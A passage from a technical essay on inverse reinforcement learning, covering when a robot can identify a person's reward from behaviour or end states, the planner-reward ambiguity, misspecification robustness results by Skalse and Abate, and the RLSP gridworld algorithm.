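Shah and colleagues gave the robot a reward built from a few features of the state, which excludes many of the alternatives above. Redistribution is impossible if the reward cannot depend on the next state, and shaping is usually ruled out because it would make the reward depend on actions as well as states.

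*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition for rewards that depend only on the current state. A known policy determines them up to an added constant if and only if a constant $\Phi$ is the only one for which

$$\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\right]$$

does not depend on the action. Since $\Phi(s)$ involves no action anyway, the condition requires that every non-constant $\Phi$ have an expected next value that Alice's choice affects in at least one state. Weather violates it. Let $\Phi$ depend only on whether it is raining. Nothing Alice does changes the expected value of $\Phi$, so her policy cannot reveal how much she likes rain.

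Rewards on states also have fewer unknowns. With 20 states, there are 19 unknowns once we ignore the constant, and the end-state distribution has 19 free numbers, so counting alone no longer rules out identifying the reward from end states. With four features, there are only four unknowns.

However, the data are no richer than before. In the example of the hall and kitchen, Alice's choices show only that she prefers the kitchen route by 4. If the designer's list contains only a feature for entering the kitchen, that feature's weight is exactly 4. If it contains only a feature for stepping from the kitchen into the garden, the weight is $4/0.9\approx4.44$. Each answer fits the data perfectly and is unique given its list, so the designer's choice of list determines which one is recovered.

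Other restrictions work the same way. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation constraint to pick one reward from each group of equivalent rewards, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that are sparse or have low rank. Cao and colleagues remark that features help with fitting but do not significantly change the problem. This is true when the features are rich enough to express the competing rewards. A short list of features excludes those rewards, and if the true reward is among them, more data will not recover it.

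### Watching the same preferences in several environments

Different data can remove ambiguity without such assumptions. Cao and colleagues start from the rewards that are compatible with one policy. For a person who maximises reward plus entropy, every one of them has the form

$$R(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v(s)$ is the total value that the person expects from state $s$ onwards. Any $v$ will do, and each one gives a different reward. The policy mixes what Alice gets now with what she expects later, and $v$ is what an observer would need in order to separate them.

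A second policy for the same reward, but with a different discount factor or different dynamics, gives a second formula with its own value function. Setting the two formulas equal produces $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the environments are *value-distinguishing*, meaning that if the two shaping terms $v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$ agree for every state and action, at least one of the value functions is constant. This normally holds when the actions have sufficiently varied effects. In the hall and kitchen, a more impatient Alice with $\gamma=0.5$ would value the kitchen route at 5 under the first reward and take it half the time. Under the shaped reward, she would value it at 9 and take it 98 per cent of the time. If the environments differ only slightly, the equations are nearly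 dependent, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

A fixed deadline can substitute for a second environment. Alice's choices change as the deadline approaches because she has less future to plan for. Cao and colleagues show that a reward that stays the same over time can then be identified up to a constant, if the final reward is known and the dynamics meet two conditions. Alice must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and her possible action sequences must divide her time among the states in sufficiently varied ways. A house where she has to alternate between upstairs and downstairs fails the first condition. Adding 1 to every upstairs reward and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from every downstairs reward leaves her behaviour unchanged, because the changes cancel out over each round trip.

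All these results start from known policies. A robot that sees only end states would have to recover the policies first. After one step from a known state, the distribution of next states is a mixture:

$$P(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The robot can solve for the action probabilities if and only if the actions' next-state distributions are linearly independent. For example, it can't distinguish two actions that have the same effect. Rooms that Alice left after a single step, from every starting state in both environments, would therefore be enough data for the theorem with two environments. For the version with a deadline, the robot would also need rooms from different stages of the episode.

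Amin and Singh give the observer more power, namely the choice of environments. They assume an optimal person and rewards on states, and aim to recover the reward up to scaling and an added constant, which they regard as mere differences of units. If the observer can choose any dynamics, the procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the person either stay in the current state or switch to its partner. Her choice shows which of the two is better. Repeating this among the winners finds the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
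2. For each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds by halving the interval until she is nearly indifferent. The odds then give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

One environment can run these tests for all states at once, so the number of environments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$ for $d$ states and accuracy $\epsilon$. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough. The constant reward is the one exception, because a person who is indifferent to everything can behave like anyone else.

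Amin and Singh also tested a weaker observer, who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With any single maze, even the best estimate was off by more than 5 on at least one square. A second maze can reveal more. In one illustration, a person always heads for square $x$, so the observer can't tell whether square $y$ also attracts her. When the walls are moved so that $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, she goes to $y$ instead, which shows that it does.

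End states would be enough for the full procedure if the robot could also decide where Alice starts, because each test leaves her in a place that reveals her choice. But each visit would show the result of only one test instead of all of them. Finding the best and worst of 100 states and then placing the other 98 would take close to 900 visits instead of 21 experiments. The robot would also have to prepare the rooms before Alice used them, whereas in the original problem it arrives after she has finished.

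### When nobody records the actions

Economists have studied people whose actions leave only indirect traces. Hu and Xin (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, ask when a sequence of states alone reveals what someone chose. In their basic case, a person either works hard or shirks, and the next value of some continuous state equals an average that depends on this choice, plus noise. For people who start from the same state, let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average next states after the two choices, and $p_t$ the probability of the first choice in period $t$. The average that the researcher sees is

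$$\mu_{t+1}=p_t\,m_1+(1-p_t)\,m_0$$

One period gives one equation for three unknowns. A second period adds one equation and one unknown, the choice probability in that period. If the noise has the same distribution in both periods and is independent of the choice, any change in the variance or skewness of the next state must come from the change in choice probabilities. The changes in variance and skewness supply the remaining two equations. Hu and Xin applied the method to US governors between 1950 and 2000, using state spending per head in place of the governors' unseen effort. They estimated that the probability of shirking was 31 per cent higher in the last year of a term than in the first.

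The theorem does not require known dynamics, which Shah and colleagues had to assume. But it does need states from before and after the choice in several periods, dynamics that stay the same, and choice probabilities that change. With only a single end state, there is no earlier state or second period to compare. The result for discrete states is closer to the room example. It uses two parts of the state that respond to the same choice independently of each other, so each is a separate measurement of that choice. For one of Alice's detours, these could be mud on a carpet and a chair pushed aside.

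In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) study rewards that can depend on the order of past events, as when coffee is worth fetching only after someone has asked for it. They recover such a reward, up to a set of equivalent rewards, from finitely many steps of behaviour. But they assume the observer knows how likely each action is after each sequence of events, which is far more than the state of a room could show.

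The nearest mathematics for end states without histories concerns particles. Guan, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Flow SDEs Have Unique Transient Population Dynamics*, consider particles that drift down an unknown landscape while random noise jostles them, and an observer who sees only how they are spread out at each time. If the spread has settled into equilibrium, the observer can learn the landscape and the noise only up to a joint rescaling. In one dimension, the processes

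$$dX=-X\,dt+dW\qquad\text{and}\qquad dY=-10\,Y\,dt+\sqrt{10}\,dW$$

both settle into a normal distribution with variance one half, although the second pulls its particles back ten times as strongly. Outside equilibrium, Guan and colleagues prove that watching the spread change over time determines both the landscape and the noise. By analogy, rooms whose condition no longer changes on average may leave the strength of Alice's preferences mixed up with her randomness. Rooms she has recently moved into would say more. The theorem itself does not cover people, who plan ahead.

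Even when a distribution changes over time, it may not reveal all the motion of its particles. A current that circulates along lines of equal density moves particles without altering the distribution, just as Alice could pace around a table in either direction and be equally likely to stand at any point around it. *Beyond Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Malysheva, 2026) shows that part of this circulation becomes detectable if one unchanging law has to explain distributions of several shapes. Finitely many snapshots can still mislead, because an elongated cloud that makes an extra half-turn between snapshots looks the same in each of them as one that doesn't.

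Nguyen and Malysheva also point to a test that applies to the room. Take the derivative of each end-state probability with respect to each reward weight and arrange the derivatives in a matrix:

$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial\,p(s_i\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta_j}$$

If the rank of $J$ equals the number of weights, no other weights close to the true ones give the same distribution of end states. Shah and colleagues' recursion can compute the derivatives in $J$. In the worked calculation, the robot could not recover both $w$ and an unknown habit because $J$ has two columns but there is only one free probability, so its rank cannot reach two. The test is local, so a distant set of weights might still fit as well as the true one.

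### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

A robot often doesn't need to recover the reward exactly. Skalse and Abate prove that all rewards compatible with a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising policy rank every policy in the same order, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The two Alices in the kitchen, for example, would agree about every plan. If the person is optimal instead, the compatible rewards have the same best policies but, in all but the simplest worlds, can rank the others differently. This matters to a robot that cannot carry out the best policy.

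This reply assumes that the observer knows the policy. It does not carry over to end states, which can be compatible with more rewards. In the room with two routes to the door, the robot does not know whether taking the left-hand route lowers Alice's reward by 0 or 2. If taking the right-hand route would lower it by 1, the robot should go left in the first case and right in the second. The ambiguity therefore affects what the robot should do even though the environment has not changed.

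The reply also weakens when the robot acts under different dynamics. Suppose a wide robot breaks the glass on the shelf 90 per cent of the time, whereas Alice broke it half the time. If Alice hates breakage, passing the shelf is now worth $0.1\times2-0.9\times6=-5.2$. If she enjoys it, passing is worth $-0.1\times6+0.9\times2=1.2$. A detour is worth $-3$, so the robot should take it if Alice hates breakage and pass the shelf if she enjoys it, although both rewards explain her behaviour perfectly.

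Skalse and Abate show that even the slightest difference in dynamics removes the guarantee. Compatible rewards can then be 1 apart, the maximum on their measure of distance between reward functions. In the glass example, rewards of 1,000 for a surviving glass and $-1{,}004$ for a broken one also average $-2$ when the chances are equal. If the chance of breakage rises to 51 per cent, the average falls to about $-22$. If the two rewards are swapped, the same change raises the average from $-2$ to about 18. This result concerns the worst compatible reward. A prior that makes enormous, nearly cancelling rewards improbable would limit the error, but that prior is again an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

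Changing the discount factor causes the same problem through shaping, unless actions don't affect what happens next. In the kitchen example, two rewards led to the same behavior at $\gamma=0.9$ but different behavior at $\gamma=0.5$, so a robot that discounts the future more heavily than Alice might choose the wrong route.

The strongest of these results depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state, redistribution is impossible and transfer can succeed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a 2022 proof that observing people in environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees transfer even if the reward is not fully identified. But restricting rewards to states does not help with things that only the robot can affect. If a vase stands on a shelf too high for Alice, her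 behaviour reveals nothing about its value to her, and that value starts to matter once a robot with a longer arm can reach the vase.

### Preferences that shift with delay

The results so far assume *exponential discounting*, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Hyperbolic discounting, the earlier explanation for putting off a tedious task, seems to fit people better. It weights a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+kt)$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit one step later has a reward of $30$. With $k=1$, the whole plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$ at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$,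 so going home looks better.

Such a person's behavior depends on how they handle the conflict. A *resolute* person joins and exercises, as planned. A *naïve* person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that they would go home, so they never join. With exponential discounting, all three would behave alike.

Skalse and Abate define noisy, Boltzmann-like versions of these people. For the naïve and sophisticated versions, they show that the policy determines the reward only up to an adapted form of potential shaping. They also consider a change to a discount function that gives the next step a different relative weight. In nearly every environment with episodes of limited length, an observer cannot use the inferred reward to work out what the person would do after this change. For every true reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour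 under the person's own discounting but different behaviour under the new discounting. With $k=1$ the next step has a weight of one half, so the result applies to exponential discounting with any factor except $\gamma=0.5$.

This is a problem for a robot meant to serve Alice's long-term interests instead of copying her lapses, and it arises even when the robot knows exactly how she discounts. The robot has less evidence when it sees only end states. Without noise, a resolute Alice leaves a membership card and worn shoes, and a naïve one leaves the card and clean shoes. A sophisticated Alice leaves neither a card nor worn shoes, so her room looks like that of someone who sees no benefit in exercise.

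## Theorems on wrong models of the human

The results so far assume the human model is known. If the robot must learn that model from the same behaviour, far more becomes ambiguous.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the human model a *planner*. A planner $p$ maps each reward function $R$ to a policy, and it contains all of a person's rationality, habits and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ is *compatible* with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. The observer knows the environment and the whole policy, which picks one action in each state.

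Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner satisfies $p(R)=\pi$. A planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward is enough to prove this. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward function. Watching Alice in more environments does not help, because for every reward function, some planner fits her behaviour in all of them.

*Regret* is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one, and it can be large when an observer cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. The observer cannot rule out that this is the human's true reward function.

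Suppose Alice always takes the detour round the vase. Let $R_\pi$ give 1 for every action that $\pi$ picks and 0 for all others. Three artificial pairs then explain her behaviour as well as the sensible one does.

| Pair | What Alice wants | How she chooses | What serving her would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | An intact vase, without too much walking | Fairly well, with some habits | Protecting the vase |
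| $(p_g,\,R_\pi)$ | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Copying her |
| $(-p_g,\,-R_\pi)$ | To avoid doing what she does | As badly as possible | Driving through the vase |
| $(p_\pi,\,0)$ | Nothing | The same way whatever she wants | Anything |

Here $p_g$ is the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. With $R_\pi$, it is also fully rational, because following $\pi$ earns the maximum reward at every step. The planner $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and $p_\pi$ ignores the reward.

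### Why simplicity does not help

The artificial pairs look contrived, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity* $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A short program can get the policy from any compatible pair, by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can build each artificial pair from the policy. So for every compatible pair, including the true one,

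$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(\pi)+c_1\;\le\;K(p,R)+c_2$$

where the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on the pair. The same holds for the other two artificial pairs, so all three are close to the simplest explanation there is.

If $-p$ is the planner that treats each reward as its negative, then $(-p,-R)$ also produces the same behaviour as the true pair $(p,R)$, and it takes only two extra minus signs to write down. A robot that gives the two pairs equal probability expects every policy to earn zero, so it has no reason to prefer one to another.

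The constants depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. The argument assumes a language that can briefly express negation or the application of a planner to a reward. Other measures of simplicity work little better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the artificial pairs still count as simple when running time is penalized, if planners can read the code of a reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs, but probably not mixtures that use one pair in some states and another elsewhere.

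They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the artificial ones, because a full account of Alice would have to specify how strongly each bias affects her in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so behaviour alone may not determine the account. If the conjecture is false, the true pair is about as simple as the artificial ones, and we still can't identify it by its simplicity.

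### What outside knowledge can settle

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. One example is the Boltzmann rule with a positive $\beta$, which excludes an Alice who tries to do badly but also excludes systematic biases that real people have.

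Such assumptions enter as prior probabilities, and observations never change them, because each observation has the same probability under every compatible pair. A blog post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions, where the choice between them makes no practical difference. The choice does matter with preferences, because a robot that serves $-R$ does the opposite of one that serves $R$. If the designer starts the robot at 99 to 1 against the mirror image, it will still be at 99 to 1 after a million rooms, though those odds may be enough to act on.

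The robot could try to learn the planner in a setting where it already knows the reward. For example, if it knows how much Alice dislikes broken cups, it could watch her walk among cups and work out how often she acts from habit. It would then know $p(R_1)$ for the known reward $R_1$, but $p(R_2)$ could still be anything for every other reward $R_2$. To apply what it learned to vases, the robot must assume that Alice plans the same way around vases as around cups. This is a modest assumption, but it would be false if she had a habit only around cups.

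Observing the person's brain raises a similar difficulty. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win and judge from his confident manner that he will. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. An observer could distinguish them by how she decides, but only if the observer knows which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

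Other outside knowledge can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, which Alice's behaviour leaves open, but only once the planner is specified. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2026 result that the reward is exactly identified if the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, the observer might know that standing still is worth nothing to Alice.

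### A definition of tolerable error

The robot therefore has to assume some model of the human, and that model will be partly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward is seriously wrong. Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the true one, each mapping reward functions to policies. Alice has the reward $R^\star$, and the robot learns her policy $g(R^\star)$ and infers a reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h)=g(R^\star)$.

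To measure the distance $d$ between $R_h$ and $R^\star$, Skalse and Abate remove the effects of potential shaping and redistribution from each reward, rescale it to length 1, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results. Without the rescaling, a very small reward and its negative would be close together even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards, which are at right angles after the rescaling, are about 0.71 apart. A reward under which all policies are equally good is 0.5 away from any reward under which some policies are better than others. The regret from choosing policies by the wrong reward, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times $d$.

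The model $f$ is *$\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with* $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. If $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, then $d(R_1,R_2)\le\epsilon$.
2. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, then $d(R_1,R_2)\le\epsilon$.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too.
4. $f$ and $g$ differ.

The important condition is the first, which requires any reward the robot infers to lie within $\epsilon$ of the true reward. The second requires the model to work at least when it is correct, which excludes cases where two errors happen to cancel. The third ensures that the robot never observes behaviour it considers impossible.

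Skalse and Abate then prove a necessary and sufficient condition. Suppose that $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$ always implies $d(R_1,R_2)=0$, as it does for the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models. Then $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g\neq f$ exactly when

$$g=f\circ t\quad\text{for some } t \text{ with } d(R,t(R))\le\epsilon \text{ for all } R$$

In words, the real Alice must behave exactly as someone who fits the robot's model and has nearly the same reward would. This is enough because the robot's answer satisfies $f(R_h)=f(t(R^\star))$, so $R_h$ is at distance 0 from $t(R^\star)$ and at most $\epsilon$ from $R^\star$. For the converse, let $t(R)$ be a reward that the robot could infer from $g(R)$.

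The habit in the worked calculation fails this test as badly as possible. When Alice did not care about the vase, she behaved like a person in the model who would accept almost three times her usual detour to save it. The two rewards rank the detour and the short path in opposite orders, so $d=1$.

### Which errors the common models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains the first conditions of this kind, for a stricter standard that allows no error. Skalse and Abate restate them in their longer paper. Whether a wrong model of the human meets this standard depends on what the robot will use the reward for.

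| Assumed model | Errors allowed if the robot must rank all policies correctly | Errors allowed if it needs only the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong $\beta$ | Any behaviour in which Alice tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness | Behaviour that fits the model for some reward with the same best policies |

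An error in the model of the human is harmless only if it affects information that the robot does not need. The frequency of Alice's mistakes shows how large her rewards are, but the robot can rank policies without knowing the overall size of the rewards. A wrong $\beta$ distorts only that size, so it does not change the ranking. Optimal behaviour contains no such unneeded information, so any error in the model can change the answer.

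This is consistent with the worked calculation, where a wrong rationality factor determined whether the robot should drive through the vase. An Alice with $b=1$ and $w=3$ ranks the options in her own room the same way as an Alice with $b=2$ and $w=2$. They disagree only about the robot's longer detour, which was never an option for her.

Recent work has used the same condition to prove positive results. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its guarantees still hold, with larger constants, if a nearby reward explains the person's behaviour. It treats a wrong level of randomness as a rescaled reward. A good fit does not show that real people meet the condition. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes errors in estimating a policy from errors in the assumed decision rule, and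 its bounds cover the estimation errors. If the person does not follow the rule, the reward that the method looks for is still well defined, but it may not be the person's own.

### Small errors in behaviour

One might hope that a model which predicts Alice's behaviour almost perfectly would recover her reward almost perfectly. Let $d^\Pi$ measure the distance between policies. Skalse and Abate prove that $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to every change that moves policies by at most $\delta$ (and produces only policies possible under $f$) exactly when

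$$d(R_1,R_2)>\epsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;d^\Pi(f(R_1),f(R_2))>\delta$$

The model of the human must map rewards that are far apart to policies that are far apart. One theorem is that no continuous model has this property for any $\epsilon<1$ and $\delta>0$, if $d^\Pi$ behaves like ordinary distance. The theorem covers both noisy models, because they are continuous.

A choice between two options shows why. If Alice prefers the first by 0.01 and $\beta=1$, she picks it 50.25 per cent of the time. If she prefers the second by 0.01, she picks the first 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. But Alice loses little when the robot gets her preference wrong, because she is nearly indifferent between the options.

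The guarantee can be restored by requiring the part of the reward that affects behaviour to have a size between two positive bounds. Fixing the overall size of the reward is not enough, because almost all of it may consist of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour. The argument for the stronger restriction is short and is not in the paper. The pairs of rewards that meet it and are at least $\epsilon$ apart form a closed and bounded set, and under either noisy model the two policies in each pair differ. The smallest difference between policies over this set is therefore above zero, and any smaller error in behaviour keeps the error in the reward below $\epsilon$.

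The upper bound also matters. If three options are worth 0, $-10$ and $-20$, Alice picks the first 99.995 per cent of the time, even if the last two values are swapped. A tiny error in her recorded behaviour could therefore hide which of those two she likes less. The argument does not establish how small an error has to be, so it offers little practical reassurance.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

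Let $f_\gamma$ be a model with discount factor $\gamma$ that potential shaping with $\gamma$ leaves unchanged. All three common models have this property. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of $\gamma_1$, but Alice's true discount factor is $\gamma_2 \neq \gamma_1$. Skalse and Abate prove that the robot's model $f_{\gamma_1}$ is then not $\epsilon$-robust against the true model $f_{\gamma_2}$ for any $\epsilon<0.5$. This holds whichever discount factor the distance $d$ uses, and however close $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are. The only requirement on the environment is that Alice's actions have some effect on what happens next.

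A small invented case shows how an error arises. Alice can eat a biscuit now, worth 1, or plant a tree that will give her an apple in 50 steps. The apple is worth $v=3$ when she eats it, and her discount factor is 0.98. Planting is therefore worth $3\times0.98^{50}\approx1.09$, and with $\beta=1$ she plants about 52 per cent of the time. A robot that knows the value of the biscuit but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 solves

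$$\hat v\times0.99^{50}=3\times0.98^{50}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\hat v=3\left(\frac{0.98}{0.99}\right)^{50}\approx1.8$$

If the robot had assumed 0.97, it would have inferred 5.0. The error grows exponentially with the delay. If the robot with $\hat v=1.8$ can now give Alice either an apple or two biscuits, worth 2 together, it will choose the biscuits, although she would rather have the apple.

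The theorem relies on a more extreme construction based on potential shaping. Suppose the reward is shaped using a discount factor of $\gamma_1$, with a potential of $x$ at one state. For a person whose discount factor is $\gamma_2$, this changes the value of a visit to that state by $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)x$. With $\gamma_1=0.99$, $\gamma_2=0.98$ and $x=1{,}000$, the change is 10, which could outweigh everything else Alice cares about.

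The harm depends on how the robot uses the inferred reward. If Alice is Boltzmann-rational and the robot plans in her environment with the same wrong discount factor, the error in its planning cancels the error in the reward. The action it calculates to be best is the one Alice takes most often, which is also the best for her. The robot above would correctly plant the tree. It goes wrong when it offers the apple immediately, because without a delay the discount factor can't offset the error in the reward.

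### Slightly wrong dynamics

The corresponding theorem for the environment concerns a model $f_\tau$, where $\tau$ is the dynamics, that is unchanged by redistribution over successor states. If the robot assumes the dynamics $\tau_1$ but the true dynamics are $\tau_2$, its model $f_{\tau_1}$ fails the same test against $f_{\tau_2}$ for every $\epsilon<0.5$, even if $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ differ only slightly and only for one action in one state.

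Skalse and Abate use a slippery floor to illustrate the problem. A person who steps right moves straight right a third of the time and slips diagonally, up or down, the rest of the time. Suppose Alice gets $-1$ for a straight step right and 2 for each diagonal one, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Heading right is worth $(-1+2+2)/3=1$ on average, so she usually heads right. An observer who thinks the floor isn't slippery concludes that she likes straight steps to the right. A robot that doesn't slip would then take those steps on her behalf, even though she dislikes them.

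As with the glass on the shelf, a much smaller error in the model leads to the worst case only if rewards are enormous. Ordinary rewards lead to milder mistakes. Suppose that walking close to a vase breaks it 2 per cent of the time and that Alice puts the loss at 100. A robot that assumes 4 per cent will infer a loss of 50 from the same behaviour. The inferred loss depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so when accidents are rare it can be far off even if the robot's estimate of their probability is wrong by only a percentage point or two.

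Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid these worst cases, provided that the true reward remains in the set. They point out that the restriction must apply to the inferred reward as well as the true one, because every true reward has some badly wrong alternative that fits the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues' robot uses features of states, which rules out the redistribution construction and usually the shaping one. The errors with the apple and the vase can still occur, because each requires only one unknown weight.

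### When the robot sees only end states

The full ambiguity between planner and reward also applies to inference from end states, because end states cannot be used to distinguish planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. Pairs that produce different policies may also fit the same end states.

The negative results about misspecification also hold when the robot sees only the end state. Skalse and Abate prove that if $f$ is not $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$, and $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, then for any function $h$, $h\circ f$ is not $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $h\circ g$. If $h$ maps a policy to the distribution of states after $T$ steps, the result for a wrong discount factor applies to a robot that sees only a Boltzmann-rational person's room. This argument doesn't cover wrong dynamics, because the robot then also miscalculates where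 Alice's actions lead, which makes its $h$ wrong. But the longer paper states its theorem on wrong dynamics for any kind of data that redistribution leaves unchanged, including end states.

The observation about cancelling errors relied on the robot seeing which action Alice takes most often, so it does not carry over to a robot that sees only the resulting state. A robot that mistakes a steel vase for porcelain could discover its error by watching her knock it over, but from the intact vase alone it infers that she was careful.

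Inference from end states remains only partly tolerant of a wrong $\beta$. Multiplying $\beta$ by a constant has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying every reward by it, so the rewards that fit the end states under a wrong $\beta$ are rescaled copies of those that fit under the right one. The error adds no ambiguity, but many different rewards may already fit. The necessary and sufficient condition requires data that determine how the reward ranks policies, which end states usually do not. If a short list of features makes end states sufficient to determine that ranking, the condition applies again, and the real rooms must look exactly like those of a model person with nearly the same reward.

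The theorems assume unlimited data, an infinite future with discounting, and a policy that does not change over time, whereas Shah and colleagues' robot sees one state after a fixed number of steps. None of the theorems covers an Alice who is still finding her way around, or a wrong $T$, although in the worked calculation a wrong $T$ alone turned weak evidence into near-certainty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption of a fixed policy and studies what an observer can infer about the reward of someone who is still learning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions an AI system might take when circumstances change, allowing for uncertainty about the system's model of the world, including how that model assigns reward. Both papers start from observed behaviour, but the robot in the room sees only a single state.

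The definition of robustness is also worst-case, so a single pair of rewards can make a model count as fragile. Skalse and Abate sketch a probabilistic version in which one chooses a set that contains the true reward with probability at least $1-\delta$, restricts the robot to inferring rewards from that set, and proves robustness within it. The inferred reward then lies within $\epsilon$ of the true reward with at least that probability. They do not carry this out for any realistic set of human preferences.

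## Gridworld experiments with exact simulation of the past

The theorems do not cover a robot that sees one state after a fixed number of steps, but Shah and colleagues tested such a robot in gridworlds small enough for a computer to calculate the probability of the observed state exactly. Their algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP), looks for the reward weights that make this state most probable.

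*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) starts from a simpler version of its algorithm, which would take far too long to run. This version simulates what Alice would do under every possible reward function and keeps the functions that could lead to the observed state. It is the accept-or-reject method of simulation-based inference, with reward functions as the parameters. Shah and Krasheninnikov expect it to work because some states take effort to maintain. If keeping a vase intact takes effort, only a small share of reward functions will lead to an intact vase, so observing one rules out most of them. Dust settles on a vase without any effort, so most reward functions lead to a dusty vase, and the dust reveals little about Alice's preferences.

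RLSP makes the search feasible by making strong assumptions. It requires known dynamics and hand-written features, and it assumes that only one person produced the state, acting according to a maximum-causal-entropy model with $\beta=1$. It also assumes that the robot knows $T$, the number of steps the person took, and that the person's plans end when the robot arrives. If the robot arrives while Alice is halfway through laying the table, it can't explain the state by inferring that she was about to finish.

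### How the algorithm works

For a given set of weights $\theta$, the robot first works out how Alice would behave. *Soft value iteration* calculates this backwards from her last step:

$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta^{\top}f(s)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),\qquad V_t(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}$$

Alice's policy is $\pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}$, where $V_t(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}$ during the episode and $V$ is zero once it is over. Ordinary value iteration would set $V$ to the largest $Q$. The logarithm of the sum is a softer maximum, which allows for the chance that Alice will pick another action.

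The robot then needs to know which way to adjust $\theta$. The gradient of the log-probability of the observed state is

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{histories}}p(\text{history}\mid s_0,\theta)\;\nabla_\theta\ln p(\text{history}\mid\theta)$$

The last factor is the gradient that inverse reinforcement learning would use if the robot had watched that history. Since the robot didn't watch any history, it averages this gradient over all possible histories, weighting each by its probability given the observed state and the current $\theta$.

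For a single history, let $F_t(s)$ be the total of each feature that Alice can expect to accumulate from state $s$ at time $t$ until the robot arrives. Shah and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(\text{history}\mid\theta)=\sum_{t=-T}^{-1}\Big(f(s_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[F_{t+1}(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big]-F_t(s_t)\Big)$$

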